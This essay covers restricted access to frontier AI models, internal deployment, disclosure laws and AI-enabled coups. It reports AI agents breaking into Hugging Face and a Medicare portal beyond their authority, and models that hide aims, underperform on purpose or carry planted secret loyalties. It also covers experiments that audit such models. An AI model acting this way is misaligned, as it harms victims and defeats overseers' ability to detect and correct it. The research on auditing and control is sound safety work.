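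Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The timing supports that suspicion. But OpenAI also agreed in June to share its next model, GPT-5.6, only with companies the administration had approved, so officials were evidently worried about more than one developer.

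### Who kept access

The order did not mention Mythos Preview, the older model, and some Glasswing members kept using it. Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security company, confirmed that they had kept access. Anthropic had invited ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, to join in late May. After the order, it told ENISA, which had not yet started using the model, that it could no longer have access.

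Constantin infers that access followed the export rule rather than merit. These three cases fit that inference but are too few to establish how Anthropic decided, and Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* notes that the company did not explain its criteria.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. According to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke those promises or circumstances changed.

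*US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026), published by Nextgov, describes the restoration. Nextgov had also reported in June that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 amid the supply-chain dispute. If that report is right, the dispute affected some of the government's own security specialists as well as foreigners.

ENISA waited much longer for access than the American institutions did. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed in September that the agency was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA was not going to receive. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first organisations outside the United States to test the original model, had not received the new version either, according to a person familiar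 with the matter.

### One supplier and one government

Two weeks without a model may not do much harm to an organisation that is still fixing flaws it has already found. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Mozilla's experience suggests that a good team can find serious flaws with a weaker model. The larger problem is that defenders had no say in the interruption and no way to predict how long it would last. Someone who relies on a model to check each new version of a program can't safely assume the model will be available next month.

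A second supplier would help if the first had a technical failure or withdrew a product, but it helps less when one government can restrict both. A European agency that turned from Anthropic to OpenAI in late June would have found OpenAI's newest model available only to partners approved in Washington. Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated by this dependence.

An open-weight model would protect foreign defenders from losing access, since no government can recall it, but attackers could use it too. A less drastic remedy would be a published rule on which foreign defenders keep access during a dispute. This would somewhat limit the United States' freedom of action, but it would let allies plan.

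The executive order that President Trump signed earlier in June asked developers to voluntarily submit their strongest models for testing before release. The order explicitly avoided a licensing system, yet within weeks the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic by letter. Anthropic says it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that requires a transparent process and technical evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", as Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports.

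The government's reasoning resembled Anthropic's in one respect. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview to give software makers time to fix their products, and the unnamed official wanted to withhold its successors to give the government time to secure its systems. Anyone who accepts Anthropic's argument should take the official's seriously, though the official's argument does not justify keeping the evidence secret.

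### Should a few companies choose the defenders?

Supporters of restricted release can point out that it benefits many people besides the chosen partners. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer. The same is true of Linux and other widely used software, so giving a model first to the people who maintain such software protects many more people than it excludes.

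That reasoning does not apply to software that an organisation writes for itself. JPMorganChase could use Mythos Preview to examine its own systems from the start, while a bank outside the programme could not. The US government could test its classified networks months before ENISA could test anything with Mythos. A private company decided which of these organisations got help first, although they all face the same attackers.

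The computer scientist Andy Konwinski objects to that kind of authority in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, published in July 2026, though he does not discuss Glasswing by name. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but argues that a handful of companies should not decide who may work with the best models. He thinks many of their leaders are thoughtful people, but that their thoughtfulness is no substitute for proper governance.

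Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy that could secretly make a model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training rival systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed it had the right to make that decision.

He also argues that safety depends on outsiders finding mistakes, as it does in medicine and aviation. This is a good reason to let independent researchers study a restricted model and check its developer's claims. It is a weaker reason to release the model to everyone, because attackers would learn from it at the same time as researchers. Mozilla's published flaw reports and the British institute's tests provided some checks on Mythos Preview, but neither could confirm Anthropic's total of thousands of serious flaws.

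Konwinski proposes a public-interest alternative to the big developers, a research commons with top researchers and enough computing power to work on frontier models. He concedes that it would have less money than the largest companies. Someone would also still have to decide who could use its most dangerous models, though it would be the commons rather than a company. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for work like Glasswing. Such a body could set the criteria for access and hear appeals from organisations it turned down.

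On 6 October Anthropic expanded another programme that lets qualifying security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models. Glasswing members will move to one of those levels. Applying under known categories is fairer than waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. Letting defenders apply would also do little to prevent a separate risk, that exclusive access could help a small group seize power.

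### How much the head start was worth

The head start had no single end date, because different people got different models at different times.

| Event | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|
| The private group reaches Mythos Preview | 0 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards | 63 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to approved partners | 80 |
| A traditional deadline for fixing a reported flaw expires | 90 |
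| Open-weight models catch up, if they are four to seven months behind | About 120 to 210 |
| The European Commission confirms that ENISA has Mythos 5 | 156 |

The open-weight row is a projection, because it applies the lag that the UK AI Security Institute measured in July to a model announced in April. The table also can't show which rival first matched Mythos Preview. Anthropic's remark about GPT-5.5 was about a few simple flaws, and a model that can find those may be much worse at finding difficult ones or turning them into attacks.

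Firefox benefited a lot from the time, because Mozilla released its 271 fixes within weeks, long before any of the later models in the table came out. Some partners had also been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. A company that needed the full 90 days to fix a flaw reported on 7 April would still have been working on it when Fable 5 came out. Whether that mattered depends on how well Fable's safeguards held. Anthropic says testers spent thousands of hours trying to break them without finding a method that worked broadly, but it expects someone to find one eventually.

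For most other software, the value is unknown. Anthropic's count of thousands of flaws is a poor measure of it, since attackers can still exploit a flaw that has been found but not fixed. A better measure would be how many serious flaws users had patched before attackers could get a comparable model. The advantage is also partly temporary. Mozilla says it has not yet found all the old flaws in Firefox, and stronger models will probably find ones that Mythos Preview missed.

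The known break-ins also don't show whether the restrictions prevented misuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. These break-ins were not misuse, because no person intended them.

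Misuse by people would be harder to trace. An investigator may learn how an attacker got into a network but not whether AI found the flaw, or which model did. The modest rise in known zero-day attacks in 2026 might mean defenders used their time well, but the count excludes any attacks that nobody noticed.

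## Models that companies use but do not release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Such early internal use is normal. While a model stays internal, only the company's leaders, staff and contractors, and anyone who breaks in, can misuse it. They are far fewer than the customers of a public model, but they can do more with the model they have access to.

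### Why an internal model can be more dangerous

An internal model is often its developer's most capable model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The wait has probably been shorter for more recent models, though companies often don't say how long it was.

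In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model, which it called Model 2, that it had no plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, generating data and longer autonomous tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so withholding Model 2 doesn't necessarily mean the company is hoarding its best work. Mowshowitz suggests that the model might be too specialised or too dangerous to sell.

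Staff may also use "helpful-only" models, which lack the safety filters that developers normally add before release. Companies have good reasons to keep such models. For example, Anthropic used one in a trial of how much Mythos Preview helped people with virology protocols, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. But an employee with access to a helpful-only model could get harmful help from it without a jailbreak.

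Filters can also be missing for less careful reasons. Anthropic has classifiers that are supposed to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap lasted eleven months at a company that publishes more about such risks than most, though it is not evidence that any contractor asked for anything dangerous.

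An internal model and the people who use it may have access to training systems, security controls and model weights. An employee could use a model to harm outsiders, as a customer can, but could also copy the weights or tamper with the data that will train the next model.

Few outsiders test these models, and a model that is never sold may have no independent testers or customers to complain about it. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report by Apollo Research, predicts that companies will keep more of their best systems to themselves, because AI that speeds up AI research helps the leading company extend its lead, and selling it would share that advantage with competitors.

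Keeping a model internal has some advantages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, acknowledges in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that secrecy gives a model some protection. Delaney and colleagues think the weights of an internal model are probably no easier to steal than those of a public one, and may be harder. Releasing a model also gives every customer a chance to misuse it, even if its safeguards stop most of them. So although internal use is riskier per person with access, it is not necessarily riskier overall.

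### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues want companies to argue, with evidence, that their internal models are acceptably safe. They divide the argument about misuse by insiders into means, motive and opportunity.

| Factor | Evidence that would reassure a regulator | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Trials in which the internal model helps with weapons or hacking hardly more than public models do | Each new model may be stronger |
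| Motive | Background checks, and few staff who raise concern | Foreign agents are hard to catch |
| Opportunity | Limited access, full logs, and a second person's approval for sensitive steps | An insider may have a foreign intelligence service helping |

An internal model adds little danger if anyone can already buy one that is just as useful to a criminal. This argument holds when the internal model is a small improvement on a released one, but not when the leap is as large as Mythos Preview.

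A developer has weak grounds for relying on a person's motives, because it can't run thousands of tests on an engineer as it can on a model. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant when he stole its exploits, so whatever vetting the company did had not stopped him from reaching the top. Developers therefore have to limit insiders' opportunities for misuse, and companies admit to a gap there. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, in which the company said its security still could not handle sophisticated insiders.

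Delaney et al. and METR both warn that employees could misuse internal models, but neither cites a case in which an AI company's staff did so to cause serious harm. The nearest incident described so far is the private group that reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, reportedly to build simple websites. Williams's insider case is better documented, but he sold exploits rather than AI.

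The lack of a cited case is only mildly reassuring, because companies have published more about what their models might do than about what their employees might do. Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sets aside threats that involve people deliberately causing harm. An employee who used a helpful-only model to plan an attack would also leave little for outsiders to find, since the evidence would be in the company's logs.

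### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

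The sources are unnamed, but part of their account has support elsewhere. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI credited an unreleased model stronger than its flagship, Astra, with a proof of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". It is fairly clear that stronger models exist and that they sometimes misbehave. The evidence for how much stronger they are, and how badly the tests went, comes mainly from the unnamed sources, whom outsiders cannot question. Some of these sources fear that executives will put profit before safety. That fear may bias how they describe the models, though it may also be why they spoke.

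In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for how it uses models itself. The company said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

Most of the sources' fears concern AI that escapes control, but one remedy under discussion would directly affect the risk of misuse. The companies could keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. This would keep the full models from outsiders, including many would-be criminals. It would also leave the companies' leaders and staff with tools that nobody else had, for as long as they chose not to release them. Business Today's account of the Axios report adds that researchers also see risks in internal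 testing and use.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already objected to that kind of arrangement in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appears. He predicts that the leaders of a project that achieves AGI would try to keep it secret for longer, fearing a public backlash, faster rivals or a government order to stop. Meanwhile, they would use it to build even more powerful systems.

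Kokotajlo's main worry is that so few people would be checking the AI. Perhaps a few dozen employees would have to work out whether it was trustworthy, and a similarly small number of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Bringing in an outside expert would risk a leak. He thinks the most likely result is an AI with goals its makers did not intend and do not notice. If the makers did get its goals right, they would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

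Kokotajlo used to think that openness was worse because it would make rivals race harder and reward whoever cut corners, which is close to Bostrom's view in 2016. Kokotajlo changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and China to learn what the companies are doing even if the American public doesn't. He points out that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project while it was still secret from Congress.

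He wants companies that reach certain test scores to publish what their best internal systems can do, explain publicly why they think the systems are safe, and let employees criticise that explanation without approval. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model still in internal use, but he doesn't propose publishing the weights.

The last proposal is in tension with the concern about insiders. If each of 10,000 researchers had a one-in-10,000 chance of misusing their access in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. The company could cut off anyone it caught, which would limit the damage but not eliminate it. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but considers the extra scrutiny worth it. His other proposals have much smaller downsides. Publishing a list of what a model can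 do doesn't let anyone use the model, though a thief may learn from the list that the model is worth stealing.

### How long two victims waited

In 2026 OpenAI's internal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools, broke into other organisations' computers. The agents were acting beyond their authority rather than being misused by people, but the incidents give a rough measure of how long outsiders can go without knowing what happens inside a company.

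The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, was the faster of the two to become public. It took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. A fuller account came only on 26 August, when OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports, according to Fortune.

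The other victim was Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which heard nothing for almost three months. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine opened non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs the events from documents the government released in November. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent took information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

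| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the files | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has the incident on record | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
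| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

The 84-day count runs from the date of the breach in the United States, 18 June, to the date of the email in Australia.

These delays had different causes. OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for up to 54 days. Its staff found it when they reviewed billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. A record of the agent's actions had existed all along, but nobody had looked at it. An employee's misuse of an internal agent could go unnoticed in the same way, particularly if the employee knew what the company monitored for.

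OpenAI knew about the breach for at least another 29 days without telling the agency. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first but should have said something sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also accepted a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

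The government was responsible for the rest of the delay. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

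Hugging Face disclosed the attack itself, without waiting for OpenAI. Services Australia had noticed nothing, so it depended on OpenAI to tell it. Many of the people whom a hidden model might harm would also be unaware and depend on the company that runs it to tell them. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

### What the reporting laws require

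California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all cover internal use to some degree. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are laws with largely identical text. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign.

| Rules | Internal use | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, and report on that risk every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
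| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Report within 72 hours |
| EU Code | Tell the EU's AI Office how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, and guard against insiders | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

All three give companies a lot of discretion. Under the state laws, a developer must describe its safeguards and follow that plan, but Delaney and colleagues point out that the laws set no minimum standard for it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, add that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what companies should disclose about internal models. A report with little detail could therefore comply. The AI Act isn't explicit about whether its duties extend to a model that a company only uses itself.

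Companies also have some flexibility over when they report. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report dated 14 August covered events up to 15 July. If staff had started using a stronger model on 16 July, the public might not have learned of it until the next report, about four to seven months later. Delaney and colleagues want companies to send the regulator a full update within 14 days when a new model seriously undermines the earlier safety argument.

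SB 53's incident rules might not have helped Australia. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as death or injury from stolen weights or a model out of control, harm from a catastrophe, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent reading files on a statistics portal probably doesn't qualify. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to tell California, not Services Australia. Australia's government is considering its own mandatory reporting, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

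Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps, but their protection is uneven. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who work on the most serious risks and report a substantial danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The ban on retaliation may not cover an engineer on another team who notices a colleague misusing a model. The RAISE Act seems to have no equivalent section, so staff in New York would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Companies that sign the EU Code promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

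None of this clearly protects an employee who talks to a journalist, as Mills's sources did. After her article appeared, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*), but they would be taking a considerable risk by speaking out.

### Would confidential reports be enough?

Companies can reasonably object that some disclosures help attackers. A disloyal employee could learn what to avoid from a description of how the company monitors its staff. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend putting everything about insiders in a separate confidential annex for regulators, and publishing a summary of the risks from the AI itself. They compare the annex to the reports of penetration testers, who break into a client's systems to find weaknesses and rarely publish the results.

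Charnock and colleagues propose something similar for most sensitive information. A company could publish a general account of what it uses a model for and give auditors or regulators the details of how much the model does unsupervised. It could reveal a new model's origins after a short delay. They concede that a company could still be embarrassed if a regulator dislikes what it finds, but avoiding embarrassment is a weak reason for secrecy.

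Concern about helping attackers justifies less secrecy than companies might like. It is a good reason not to publish the rules for detecting a rogue employee, but a poor reason to hide that a model exists, roughly what it can do, or how many people can use a version without safety filters. Delaney and colleagues would put that number in the confidential annex, but an attacker would learn very little from it. Nor does the concern justify a delay in telling the victim of a break-in. OpenAI could have told Services Australia privately in August and let it fix the portal before anyone else heard.

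Someone also has to check that a company redacts only what it should. In its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed text that it thought would increase the risk of misuse or expose commercial secrets. It promised to show the full version to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. This is better than asking the public to trust the company, although Anthropic still decides what to redact.

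Written reports also contain only what the company knows, so in July OpenAI could not have reported the Medicare breach. Outside testers can find problems that a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Only a few trusted people need that kind of access, so it adds much less risk than Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers would.

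Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reporting has little value unless regulators have people who can understand the reports and the power to act on them. A regulator that collects information about every developer's security weaknesses also becomes an obvious target for spies. It could reduce that danger by inspecting the most sensitive material at the company's offices instead of keeping copies.

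Confidential reporting also depends on officials being willing to disclose the facts when they should. On 18 September, three days after Services Australia had taken the Medicare portal offline, its security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. He may have wanted time to check for other damage. But the public then depended on two organisations to disclose the breach, and both had reason to be embarrassed by it. An official who was himself misusing a company's model would have a much stronger reason to keep the company's reports secret.

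## Exclusive access, secret loyalties and the seizure of power

Nobody has used AI to seize control of a country, but Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in detail how someone could in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, and that they could overthrow even an established democracy. Most of these people would already have authority over the AI they misused, so they would not need to steal it.

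The argument has four premises:

1. Seizing power has needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do those people's work.
3. A few leaders could have that AI to themselves, or could have it built to obey them.
4. Secrecy could keep everyone else from noticing in time to stop them.

If all four are true, a small group or even one person could take over a state with hardly any human help. Forethought's researchers call the risk "alarmingly high" but give no probability. They think countermeasures could make it very low if work on them starts early.

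### Three risk factors

An institution's AI could be openly loyal to its leader. In one of the researchers' hypothetical examples, an army rushing to deploy robot soldiers has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. The robots then carry out some of his illegal orders, even though nobody gave them a secret loyalty.

AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the army or ministry that uses it while working for someone else. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely beneficiary, because executives have so much power over how their companies build models. A government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also create such a loyalty.

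Exclusive access is dangerous even if no government or army uses disloyal AI. If only a few people could use an AI that was far better than any other at hacking, weapons design or political strategy, they could break into military systems, secretly build their own armed force, or outmanoeuvre their opponents within the law.

Each risk factor makes the others worse. An executive with sole use of the best AI could plant a secret loyalty in a model that auditors with weaker tools can't find. If the company's AI workers openly obeyed him, they could plant it for him without any human employee having to know. A model that secretly served him could also hide abilities from everyone else by performing badly for them, which would give him exclusive access to those abilities.

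This argument applies only to AI well beyond that of April 2025, better than the top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power. An AI's loyalties, open or secret, also matter much less if governments and armies don't rely on AI. The argument doesn't require a single leading developer, though Forethought's researchers think the risk would be much higher with only one. It also doesn't require developers to have reliable control over what they build. A leader might attempt a coup with AI that later turned against him too, though the AI's rebellion would not count as misuse.

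### The people a coup needs

The first premise is mostly sound, but a coup can succeed with fewer active supporters than it suggests. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could stop other forces from intervening. Robots could replace those battalions, but that wouldn't make the rest of the army stand aside. Forethought suggests that plotters could use AI to make success look inevitable, for example by hacking military communications or corrupting an AI adviser that most officers trusted. This seems possible, but it's hard to predict how frightened or angry soldiers would react.

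Needing many helpers also protects against secret plans less than the argument implies. The Soviet Union kept its germ weapons programme secret for years although tens of thousands of people worked on it. A plotter with human staff might also keep a plan secret, so the bigger change from using AI instead may be that he would not have to persuade it of anything.

An elected leader can also dismantle the checks on his power step by step, with little or no force. To do this, he needs officials to spy on opponents and enforce laws selectively, but they can delay, refuse or talk to a journalist. Governments also have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour could remove both limits, probably sooner than robots could replace soldiers, because it needs little new machinery.

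How soon AI could do all this work is uncertain. Forethought's researchers estimate that by 2030 a company could run millions or billions of AI workers at once, but only if each is as efficient as a human brain. According to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, a 2026 post, AI models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and help target weapons. The people working alongside these models can still refuse an order. In hacking, AI has come closer to doing the work without people, since OpenAI's agents broke into real organisations' computers in 2026 without anyone asking them to.

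### How exclusive access is

As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge that Forethought uses to count leading developers. These three companies compete with one another. Five developers each had large amounts of compute at the end of 2025, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. The public evidence therefore doesn't show the degree of concentration that the scenario depends on, although companies may have much stronger models that they use only internally.

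The researchers expect the number of leading developers to shrink as training costs rise. It could also shrink if a government merged the projects, or if the first company to automate AI research pulled far ahead of the others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that the first project to build AGI could determine the future of the whole world, depending on the speed, scale and concentration of progress. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace. But rivals who automated their research soon afterwards would speed up too, so the lead need not be permanent.

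Access could also narrow within a company. Many employees could use helpful-only models in 2025, but Forethought expects companies to limit the most dangerous abilities to fewer staff. Chief executives might still demand unmonitored access for themselves, and heads of state might demand it too, citing national security. Once AI did the research, a company would have less reason to give human researchers access. Access could narrow in this way at several rival companies at once, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

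Claude Mythos Preview makes one of the researchers' routes to a coup, hacking an army that relies on autonomous weapons, somewhat more plausible. Because the model finds serious software flaws quickly, plotters would need fewer specialists to disrupt communications or other infrastructure. A small group might not have to overpower the state if it could delay the state's response at a critical moment. But plotters would have to do much more than find flaws to take command of an army.

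Anthropic's decision to give the model to defenders first makes this route harder, because plotters would have to act before defenders could fix the flaws. About 200 organisations took part, so access was also far from exclusive. However, plotters would have reason to pressure or infiltrate a company that decides who can use such a model.

The June export order showed that the government could quickly override such a company. The government could use that power to stop a chief executive plotting against the state, but a president could abuse it to reserve the best models for his allies.

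### Finding hidden loyalties

The chance that others would notice in time depends partly on whether auditors can find a secret loyalty. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving models hidden dispositions and seeing who can find them.

In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues trained a model to seek high scores in training by exploiting flaws in how its answers were marked, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who had not been told the aim then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes another experiment from 2025, in which auditors who could only question models from outside failed to identify those that were underperforming on purpose. That result supports the concern that a secretly loyal model could hide its abilities from everyone but its master.

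Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a repeatable test, so they replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Four of the models had a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator made ten guesses about each model's behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and 58% with the best extra tool. On the group of models hardest to audit, it averaged 22%, and no tool raised its success rate by more than about two percentage points.

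These figures cover all the behaviours, including obvious ones such as constant flattery, so they don't show how often the investigator found a secret loyalty. The investigator was also one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might do better. But unlike a real auditor, it already had the information that there was something to find.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran the most direct test in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They gave open-weight models of three sizes a hidden loyalty to one politician. In certain circumstances, the models encouraged users to commit extreme acts in the politician's favour. Otherwise, they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations designed to bring it out, but in no more than 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

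Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models in five different ways, with prompts based on how much an auditor might know.

| What the auditor knew | Share of answers that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that brought out this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it served, but not the circumstances | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and the questions |

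None of the 450 answers each model gave at the first three levels exposed the loyalty. An automated auditor that held longer conversations also couldn't reliably tell these models from ordinary ones. Even when the auditor had been given both the politician and the circumstances, its results were hard to interpret because ordinary models also gave some answers that looked loyal.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger took samples of 100 training conversations and had another AI model rate how worrying each conversation was. When an eighth of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the harmful part. When the share was about 3%, one of three did. Finding even one could start an investigation. But the samples should have contained about 12 and three harmful conversations respectively, so most of them probably didn't get the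 highest rating. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* also warns that innocent-looking data can pass on hidden traits.

These were small models with a crude loyalty, and Lamerton and Roger did not examine their internals, which might have revealed more. A plotter would probably want AI that could judge for itself how to serve him in any situation, and it is still unknown whether anyone can build that with current methods. The experiments are good evidence that questioning a model from outside is a weak test for a narrow loyalty, but much weaker evidence on whether a full investigation, with the training data and the company's records, would miss a broad one.

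Grok 4 is the nearest example of a secret loyalty in a commercial product. In July 2025 the model looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. His company, xAI, said this was unintended. People found out about it, so it doesn't show how hard a deliberately hidden loyalty would be to detect.

Someone has to plant a secret loyalty, which gives defenders some advantages. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an outside attacker must get through controls on the developer's systems and may leave traces in logs or code. These advantages are smaller against an executive, who might be able to weaken the controls and delete the logs.

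A secret loyalty also has to serve someone in particular. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, argues that this gives defenders a starting point. Auditors could test for loyalty to each likely beneficiary, but testing 50 of them in 50 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 50,000 conversations. They would do better to start with the few people who could use a loyal army or government.

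### Forethought's remedies

Forethought's researchers want rules that make AI obey the law and refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty. They also want no single person to command enough military AI to stage a coup. To prevent exclusive access, they would share dangerous capabilities with several institutions, but not all in the same way.

| Capability | Who should have access or oversight, according to Forethought |
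|---|---|
| Designing weapons | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing it |
| Hacking | At first, only people who secure critical systems, under close monitoring |
| AI research | Employees and auditors, so that they can detect sophisticated loyalties |
| Political and other strategy | The public where possible, or otherwise a wide range of institutions and parties |

The researchers also want developers to disclose who uses their AI, what they use it for and how much compute they use. Trusted outsiders would see the details of sensitive uses, and the public would get a redacted version. An executive who diverted many of the company's chips to a private project would have to explain the diversion or falsify the records.

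The researchers recommend giving auditors who look for secret loyalties access to the model's internals, its training data and the history of the code that produced it. The experiments support this, since questioning models from outside worked so poorly. The researchers also recommend that developers record a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training, so that later checks could show whether someone had altered it. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that was already there when it was recorded.

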